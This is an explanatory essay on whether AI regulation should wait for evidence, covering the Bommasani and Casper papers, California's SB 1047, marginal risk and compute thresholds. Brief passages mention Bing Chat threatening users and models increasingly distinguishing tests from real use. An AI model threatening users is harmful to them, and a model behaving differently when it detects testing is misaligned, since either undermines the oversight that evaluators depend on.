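# Should AI regulation wait for evidence? The debate between Bommasani, Casper and their co-authors

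## How the dispute began

Evidence-based AI policy is the idea that governments should base their rules for artificial intelligence on scientific findings and systematic analysis. Almost no one opposes this in general, but it is harder to apply when the findings are thin, as they are for the gravest harms that people fear from AI, and a legislature must decide whether to act anyway. In September 2024 Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, asked that the evidence behind any "highly committal" policy meet a high standard. Rishi Bommasani is a researcher at Stanford University, and his sixteen co-authors include the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. Five months later Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such demands can delay the rules that would produce the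 evidence. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell work at MIT, and David Krueger works at the Canadian AI institute Mila.

### California's SB 1047

Both papers arose from a fight over a California bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and both chambers had passed it by the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, plus expensively modified versions of them. A cut-off based on the amount of computing is called a compute threshold. It serves as a proxy for danger, on the assumption that larger training runs produce more capable and therefore more hazardous models.

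Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to cover how the developer would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, and could not have punished employees who disclosed dangers to the authorities.

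The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion is close to the idea researchers call marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines.

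Nearly all of these duties concerned what developers test, write down and report. But one clause forbade a developer to release a model, or put it to ordinary use, if doing so carried an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Casper and colleagues would later build their case on this difference, between what they call process regulation (rules on how developers work) and substantive regulation (limits on what they may do with their systems). If a violation of SB 1047 caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The developer of a model that only just crossed the $100 million line would thus have faced a first penalty of up to about $10 million.

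### The letters and the veto

Democrats in Washington argued most forcefully that the evidence was missing. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the mass-casualty kind from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that the bill relied on safety standards and evaluations that did not yet exist.

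Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered four days later that the dangers were well documented. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their own models, and that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected AI to be able to create novel pathogens soon. On the missing standards, he argued that a legislature that waits for standards to become completely clear will never legislate. Casper's group would later make a fuller version of this argument.

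Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats in the House then took the matter to Governor Gavin Newsom in an open letter of 15 August. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), they told him that methods for understanding and reducing AI safety risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". (Casper and colleagues credit the "little scientific evidence" sentence to the letter to Newsom; it stands in Lofgren's earlier letter to Wiener.)

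In a third letter, written on 19 August after the State Assembly had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". Yet they supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers and welcomed its new public reporting requirements, which they said would increase transparency into frontier systems "and their true risks". So two of the bill's firmest critics wanted less evidence before accepting rules that produce information than they did for restrictions.

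Lofgren was right that nobody could point to a mass-casualty event. Wiener instead offered expert warnings and the developers' own accounts of what their models might eventually do. Whether these count as evidence, or only as a reason to look for it, depends on a standard that neither of them had spelled out.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected first to the threshold. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too broad because it applied stringent standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that a Californian approach might well be warranted, "but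 it must be based on empirical evidence and science".

People still repeat that last phrase, and it makes the veto message sound more one-sided than it is. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His worry about small models was itself a forecast, and the message gives no data for it. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

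It is hard to say how much the evidence argument influenced Newsom. Google and the open-source developer Mozilla also opposed the bill, mostly on other grounds, and Newsom began his argument in the veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### What counts as evidence

The phrase "evidence-based" comes from medicine. In the early 1990s a group of physicians around Gordon Guyatt at McMaster University in Canada began pressing doctors to base treatment on systematic research and to rely less on habit, authority and reasoning from physiology. Many health bodies now use GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of findings on four levels from very low to high. Randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment by chance, start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for faults such as bias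 or imprecision, and occasionally raise it.

Governments borrowed the idea, and the United States wrote it into law. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, or Evidence Act, which President Trump signed in 2019, requires federal agencies to draw up plans for building evidence, to share non-sensitive data so that others can use it for research, and to appoint an officer to oversee the evaluation of their programmes. These duties require agencies to gather evidence but do not bar them from acting before they have it.

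Economic policymakers work to a different standard from health policymakers, accepting theory and forecasts alongside data. A central bank raises interest rates because its models predict inflation, without waiting for a randomised trial. AI policy has no settled standard. Researchers can run trials on parts of the problem, such as whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a chatbot than with a search engine, but they can't run a trial on the catastrophe itself. Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047 looks strong by a drug regulator's standards. A central bank would at least consider warnings like Wiener's, though it would want to see the model behind them. Bommasani and colleagues ask for a "high evidentiary standard" without saying which of these traditions it should come from.

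### Precaution and the evidence dilemma

The precautionary principle, made famous by environmental law, is the usual rival to a demand for evidence. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Under Principle 15, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the weak form of the principle, because it rules out only one reason for delay, and a government that accepts it can still reject a given rule as too expensive.

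The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists held that whoever proposes an activity should bear that burden, rather than the public. For AI, this would mean that developers must show a model is safe before releasing it, so they could not release it while evidence was lacking. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that forgoing a technology also has dangers, so a principle that forbids every unproven risk would rule out every option, including doing without the technology.

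SB 1047 fell between the two. Developers would have had to assess their models before release and take reasonable care, but they would not have needed a licence or an official's approval, a point Wiener stressed to Lofgren. If the state thought a developer had broken the rules, it would have had to go to court.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a newer, neutral term for the problem, "evidence dilemma", in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on advanced AI that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. As they describe it, AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

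Two of the report's findings show why the data come slowly. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests did not establish this either. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

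Suppose a rule costs C and would avert a loss H that otherwise has probability p. On a simple calculation, the rule is worth having when p × H is greater than C. Those who ask for strong evidence want good grounds for p before a rule is adopted. Those who lean towards precaution point out that when H is enormous, even a small p can justify the rule. The calculation also leaves out time. Waiting is worthwhile only if p becomes clearer early enough to be useful, which may not happen if the companies that hold the relevant information have no duty to share it. C also differs between rules, and a duty to register a model costs far less than a ban on releasing it.

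### The exchange and how to read it

Bommasani's group published its statement on 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and cited the debate over the bill as a sign that the field had no agreed evidence base. The Pitfalls paper followed in February 2025. Newsom had convened a working group under Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. As Senator Scott Wiener's office recounts in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the working group issued a draft in March 2025 and its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on 17 June. On 31 July 2025 Bommasani's group restated its position in the journal *Science*, in an article that cited the Pitfalls paper and added Cuéllar and Chayes as authors.

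Casper and his co-authors call evidence indispensable, but they object to how high the bar for it is set and to what that bar blocks. They anticipated that their title might make them look like opponents of evidence, and addressed this early in the paper under the ironic heading "Nope, I'm against evidence-based policy". Bommasani's group does not oppose regulation. In their statement, they take no position on SB 1047, and they call for more transparency from developers and an early-warning system to detect dangerous capabilities.

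Casper and colleagues do not defend strong precaution either. They mention the precautionary principle only in passing, to note that the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against it. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" argument for postponing substantive rules. Most of the fifteen regulatory goals they propose are duties to assess, document and report, and none would require a developer to prove a model safe before release. They do go beyond Rio in treating uncertainty as a positive reason to pass rules, specifically rules that reduce it, whereas Principle 15 only rules out using uncertainty as a reason to hold back.

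The camps overlap. Narayanan signed the 2024 statement and is now a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, as are two of his co-signatories, Alondra Nelson and Gaël Varoquaux. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 edition and worked on the earlier ones. The Pitfalls paper thanks Bommasani and Song for discussions. This overlap is weak evidence of agreement on policy, because the report recommends no policies and people can describe a dilemma together while disagreeing about how to resolve it.

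## The case for holding AI policy to a standard of evidence

In their September 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues take a position between people who want strong regulation against extreme risks and people who want none because they fear it would slow innovation. They write that scientific understanding of AI risks is "quite limited" and that researchers disagree about which risks deserve priority, if or when they will materialise, and who should be responsible for them. They therefore call for strong evidence behind "highly committal" policy. They warn that without a clear understanding of the risks, significant legislation may do more harm than good.

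Bommasani's group does not define "highly committal" or give an example of a law that backfired in this way. A law could do so if it required developers to run expensive tests for the wrong danger. Their safety staff would then have less time for the right one, and small firms might give up. But this is a prediction about legislation, as Wiener's warnings were predictions about models, and the group sets a high standard of evidence only for claims about models.

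Most of the statement is a plan of work with five priorities: understanding the risks, making AI development more transparent, detecting dangers early, developing defences, and reducing fragmentation among AI researchers. The risks to study range from scams and discrimination to biosecurity and "extreme risks". An early-warning system would combine laboratory tests, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously, with reports of real misuse after release. The group is more tentative about transparency. It expects disclosure requirements to help and thinks a registry of capable models might, but it leaves open who should report what to whom.

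The group also proposes a series of meetings to work towards four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a "blueprint" that matches policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues find these "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague". They point out that a public database of AI risks, the AI Risk Repository, arguably met the first milestone before the statement appeared. Their complaint is fair, because the milestones have no dates and no test of completion. A lawmaker who waited for them could not tell when they had been met.

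### The blueprint and if-then commitments

The statement's blueprint would list conditions that may arise, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, and propose a response to each. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-enabled cyberattack is could still agree on what a government should do if a model proved able to carry one out.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in 2024 that the blueprint strongly resembles an if-then commitment, a rule agreed in advance that a stated finding triggers a stated response. It used an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. Suppose tests show that a model can replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers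 that make up the trained system, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. In the blueprint, the model's ability to advise would be the condition, and the limits on release and storage would be the response, required only if a model showed that ability.

Someone still has to run the tests in the meantime. Transformer doubted that companies under competitive pressure would keep promises they were free to break. It favoured a law requiring developers to write such commitments and keep them, without dictating the content, which was roughly the approach SB 1047 had taken. Transformer also warned that lawmakers might be too late if they began only after a model had crossed the threshold and then needed another 24 months. So the blueprint probably needs some early legislation to work, even though it can look like a reason to wait.

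It also needs tests that people can trust. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for their role in such schemes. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the response never starts, and the developer and the government may both believe the scheme is working.

### Forecasts of extreme risk

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the precautionary principle, have a more basic objection to early action. In a passage from their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks), because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". As Casper and colleagues summarise the argument, policymakers should therefore stay noncommittal and not act on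 speculative estimates.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses. Where there are no records, a well-tested theory is sometimes enough, as when astronomers calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. For an AI catastrophe there is no record of past cases and no such theory, so forecasters who put the chance at 5 percent and at 0.05 percent have no agreed way to settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can supply the probability p needed to weigh a rule's cost C against p × H.

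This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers but a weaker reason to hold back on regulation, because someone who cannot estimate p cannot call it negligible either. A decision to leave models unregulated also depends on some view of p, even if it is unstated. The argument does support a preference for rules that make sense whether p is large or small. A cheap reporting duty or an if-then commitment would qualify, but a ban on training large models would be hard to justify without some idea of p.

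### Marginal risk

Bommasani's group wants researchers to measure marginal risk, so that policy does not blame AI for dangers that were there already. Take a novice who wants to make a dangerous pathogen and can already use a search engine. The added risk from a model is then

marginal risk = P(success with the model and a search engine) − P(success with a search engine alone).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a way to estimate this. Researchers ask novices to simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. Suppose 10 percent succeed with a search engine alone and 15 percent when they also have the model. The model accounts for 5 percentage points. If 10 percent succeeded in both groups, restricting the model would achieve nothing against this threat, however alarming its answers looked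 on the screen. (A full estimate would also need to cover how many people try and whether they could get the materials.)

Even this simple comparison is hard to do well. By the usual statistical formula, a trial needs nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent. A trial with 50 in each group would probably find no significant difference, which a reader could easily mistake for proof of safety.

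Much of the published evidence does not measure how much AI models help novices create biological threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. That score measures the model's knowledge, not how much a novice could do with it. The report also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. This statement is more relevant, but it was the developer's judgement about its own product.

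The choice of baseline can also change the answer. If an assessor counts last year's AI models among the existing technologies, each new model may add only a little risk, and these small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Casper and colleagues reply that forecasts of future marginal risk "will always be speculative to some degree". This is a serious problem for Casado's position because a law written this year applies mostly to models that nobody has built yet, and trials on today's models cannot measure how much risk those models will add. If lawmakers also refuse to act on forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise,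 they can regulate a danger only after it has arrived. Bommasani's group does use a forecast to argue for an early-warning system, predicting in the statement that "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" are likely to emerge soon.

### The restatement in *Science*

When the group restated its position in *Science* in July 2025, it gave policy a second task. Evidence should inform policy, as before, but policy should also speed up the production of evidence. In an interview that day, in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the purpose was "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". (Stanford HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI.)

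The group sorts risks by the strength of the evidence, following the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. It counts scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and violations of privacy as harms that AI already causes. It finds only partial, though possibly growing, evidence for large-scale disruption of the labour market, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of human control over AI. SB 1047 mostly addressed these less certain risks. In 2024 the group might have been expected to call for more research on them before legislation. It now treats experts' disagreement about them as a reason for governments to help produce the missing evidence, and makes six recommendations.

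| Recommendation | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Encourage testing before release, by developers and trusted outsiders | What a model can do before the public has it, and how far to trust the tests, since testers would disclose who paid them and what access they had |
| Require major AI companies to disclose more about safety | What a company does to reduce risk, and how much risk its own tests find |
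| Monitor harm after release | Which harms occur in practice, and how people use the models |
| Protect independent researchers | Flaws that a company has missed or would rather not publicise |
| Strengthen society's defences | Little that is new, since it addresses known weaknesses such as poor computer security |
| Help scientists form a consensus | Where experts agree, and what exactly they dispute |

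Independent researchers need protection because they often have to break a model's safeguards to find out how easily a criminal could. This violates most companies' terms of service, so the researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit. The group proposes a "safe harbour" that would give immunity to researchers who follow set rules and responsibly report what they find.

The recommendation on consensus is the least developed. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) later argued that there is no real mechanism for forming a consensus, and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should provide that mechanism. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors seek agreement through discussion rather than votes, use standard terms for degrees of likelihood, and record dissent. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding,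 but thinks it can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, since a consensus on regulation would affect sponsors far more than the acceptance of a paper does.

The restatement makes real concessions. The authors admit that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and give the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples. Citing the Pitfalls paper, they also acknowledge that evidence-based policy has sometimes promoted bad outcomes. They list many of their company positions, after Casper's group complained of undisclosed industry ties. Most importantly, they now ask governments to require major companies to make disclosures to the public as well as to officials. In 2024 they had said that what such a requirement should cover needed further study.

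The authors do not repeat the demand that "highly committal" policy meet a high standard, but they also do not set a lower standard or say how much evidence would justify restricting a model. They still recommend marginal risk as the measure. They note that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use if-then rules, but they leave such rules for AI to future work, so after ten months the blueprint still contained no conditions or responses.

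### What companies disclose

The *Science* article cites the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani helps to produce, as evidence that companies keep too much to themselves. The index scores AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much they publish about how they build their models, what risks the models pose and how people use them. The 14 companies in the 2024 edition scored an average of 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, put the average at 40.

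The drop does not mean that companies disclosed a third less, because both the test and the group of companies changed. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from CRFM, the Stanford centre that runs the index, the new edition scores 13 companies, adds indicators and sets a higher bar on several old ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney entered for the first time, and newcomers with low scores would lower the average even if the other companies' scores stayed the same. Still, scores also fell sharply for companies that appear in both editions. Meta went from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports. It is unclear how much of that fall comes from the harder test.

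The variation between companies' scores in the index supports mandatory disclosure better than the average score does. Stanford HAI finds that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, more than on industry-wide incentives. If so, waiting for voluntary disclosure will produce good evidence about the companies that want to share it but little about the rest.

### Compute thresholds as a test case

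Any disclosure rule has to specify whom it covers, and governments have mostly decided this by the amount of computing used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues objected that there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers", and the tenfold gap suggests they were right. They called for more rigorous studies to establish the criteria. But they were discussing transparency requirements, which are hardly "highly committal", so in practice they asked for evidence on more kinds of policy than their headline principle covers.

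Casper and colleagues accept that computing power can be a poor proxy for danger. For substantive rules, such as a ban on certain uses, they would want costs and benefits weighed carefully, though they think computing thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. They see little downside to using thresholds for process rules, such as requiring developers to register any model above a set level. The government would learn who is building the most powerful systems, and at worst some companies would do more paperwork than the regulator intended, a risk Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible".

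In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone, but suggest that it may work best as a low-cost first filter for identifying developers that deserve a closer look. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training begins. They learn a model's test results only after building it, and its effects on society only after release, so a rule about handling training data cannot depend on test results. However, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and compute does not reflect how many people will use a model or for what. Developers have also begun to spend more compute on running models, which a training threshold does not count.

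The argument went on for two years with little data from inside the companies. Training compute is among the things they disclose least, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released some of his company's figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from his account that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that Anthropic had been proposing 10^25 since June, although the change might affect it more than most of its competitors.

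Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, used 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, and one more small improvement would bring it below the threshold.

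These figures weaken the Pitfalls paper's defence of thresholds but don't defeat it. Casper's group had considered only the downside of covering too many models, and the 10^26 threshold covered too few. A government still learns more from an incomplete register than from none. But officials who assumed it covered the whole frontier would have the "false sense of security" that Newsom warned of in his veto, even if he was thinking of small, specialised models. If the paperwork is as light a burden as Casper's group says, the sensible response is to lower the threshold, revise it regularly and test the models it covers more closely. That is close to the California Report's first filter.

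The figures also support Casper's side on a larger point, that regulation can produce evidence. Bommasani's group had asked for studies to establish the right criteria, but McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. Those estimates were corrected only because the company chose to publish its figures. A duty to report training compute would have given regulators the same information earlier, and from every developer it covered.

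Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems. His proposal is an if-then commitment with numerical limits. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems.

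## The case that demands for evidence delay regulation

Bommasani's group treats limited evidence mainly as a gap for researchers to fill. Casper and colleagues think more research of the same kind would leave much of that gap unfilled, because companies hold the most useful information, researchers study what is easy to study, and industry funds much of the work. A government that waits may therefore be waiting for evidence that nobody has a reason to produce. Casper and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025, but its survey of national laws still describes the laws as of February 2025.

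### Six ways the evidence can mislead

The paper starts with what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. It could not directly harm anyone, and Microsoft patched the problems, but the company never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind them. The public at least saw the behaviour in this case, but when a model misbehaves inside a company, outsiders may not know to ask for an explanation.

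Researchers also neglect effects that are hard to measure. They can easily check whether a language model makes openly hateful statements about a group, and developers can train it not to. Models trained this way still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Ren and others, who found that many standard tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general ability. On such a test, a developer could appear to make a model safer just by making it more capable.

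A good safety record can also mislead when the harm is rare and large. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986, and the paper attributes engineers' neglect of safety warnings to the earlier successes. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. But Challenger illustrates a badly placed burden of proof better than it illustrates a lack of data. Engineers at the booster manufacturer had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and argued against launching in the cold, and managers in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

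Two of the biases come from who the researchers are. Casper and colleagues describe them as mostly white or Asian, English-speaking men who are much richer than most of humanity. Western work on fairness tends to concentrate on race and gender, so it can miss discrimination by caste or religion in India. Casper and colleagues also doubt that the field values people's interests as highly as performance. They cite Abeba Birhane and colleagues' study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values such as performance appeared far more often than those concerning users' rights and ethics. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, adds that only 2 percent of the papers mentioned any negative potential. But a paper on faster training has little reason to discuss harm, and the sample ends before chatbots turned AI safety into a large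 research field.

(The magazine's newsletter names Laura Hiscott as the author of *Smokescreen*, while its website lists the article under Casper (2025). The byline on the article itself is the better guide, though the two may have worked on it together. It follows the Pitfalls paper too closely to count as independent support.)

The last source of bias is money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty and 97 percent of ethics faculty had worked for large technology companies or taken their money. In their version for the blog track of ICLR, another AI conference, Casper and colleagues also accuse companies of "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work when it is no more useful for safety than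 for anything else. The September text omits this accusation.

These biases are good reason to think the published evidence is incomplete, but weaker reason to think the danger is greater than it looks. Industry funding probably makes findings more reassuring, but nobody knows whether the effects that are hard to measure would make AI look more or less dangerous. The biases also concern very different harms, and better data on caste discrimination would not help a legislature assess the risk of biological weapons.

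### What regulators receive

If companies distort the evidence, some of the distortion might appear in what they send to regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies, then compared businesses with universities, civil society groups, governments and others.

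They found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites and were not reliably more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Across all groups, 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 percent of self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of those citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with about 39 percent for universities.

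Tran and colleagues think this record conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as "a potential delay tactic". Their numbers do not establish that, because they counted citations without examining how commenters used them and did not check whether the businesses that cite little are the same ones that demand evidence. They also could not measure any effect on regulators, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, testimony and the media. And if industry money shapes university research, that influence can reach regulators through universities' comments, where counting citations would not distinguish it from independent evidence.

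### The tobacco comparison and false alarms

Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have often used scientific uncertainty to delay it. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they point to the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and told the public it was too early to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

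"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" also includes three quotations with the subjects blacked out, for readers to guess who said what. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the physicist Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and one from the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom about SB 1047. The quotations do sound alike, but that proves little, because an honest sceptic and a paid one would both say that the evidence was insufficient. The tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already existed, since the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe.

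The ozone layer is a closer precedent. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases used in spray cans could destroy ozone, the United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, and scientists reported the hole over Antarctica only in 1985. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Oreskes and Conway write that the prediction "motivated people to check for damage". The Pitfalls paper recommends this order of events for AI. However, the chemists could test the reactions behind their prediction in a laboratory, and AI forecasters have no such theory to test.

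All these cases are well known partly because the harm proved real, so a fair test would also count the warnings that came to nothing. In the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms, in which a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. One was the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, or no government had regulated.

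That is a strong answer to people who say that regulators often chase imaginary dangers, even though it comes from a report that favours precaution. But it doesn't show what share of all early warnings prove right, because a list of alleged overregulation will miss many warnings that governments ignored and everyone then forgot. The review also covered health and environmental hazards, and scientists usually knew more about those than anyone knows about future AI.

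AI companies also discuss danger more openly than tobacco companies did. Hiscott concedes that some AI leaders highlight the risks of the technology they are building. She suggests a cynical explanation, that they may want to look like the only people able to solve the problem and so gain more control over their own oversight. This is possible but hard to test, because both hiding a risk and announcing it would count as evidence of guilt. Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat supports her side better. Companies can speak freely about risk in general and still keep quiet about a particular failure, without any tobacco-style conspiracy.

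### Casado's essay

Casper and colleagues call the 2024 statement's milestones too vague, and worry that others could use similar arguments to "muddy the waters and stymie policy action". *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) may be an example. In it, Casado, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, calls for governments to wait until they understand marginal risk. He also writes that supporters of "common-sense AI regulation" were relieved by the veto of SB 1047. Casper and colleagues quoted him in the ICLR version of their paper but dropped the quotation from the September text.

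Casado says that "a highly respected collection of organized experts" shares his view that the discussion of marginal risk still rests on research questions and hypotheticals. He does not name them, but they are probably the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement, who less than three months earlier had recommended studying marginal risk. However, several of them had also worked on a 2024 paper about open AI models that set out a framework for marginal risk, and he may have had that paper in mind.

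If Casado did mean the signatories, he changed their idea of marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues count any risk that AI adds to a danger, old or new. Casado defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". A model that doubled the number of successful scams would add a great deal of marginal risk under the signatories' definition and perhaps none under his, since fraud is old. He also makes research on marginal risk a condition for new kinds of regulation, and leaves out the signatories' calls for transparency and early warning.

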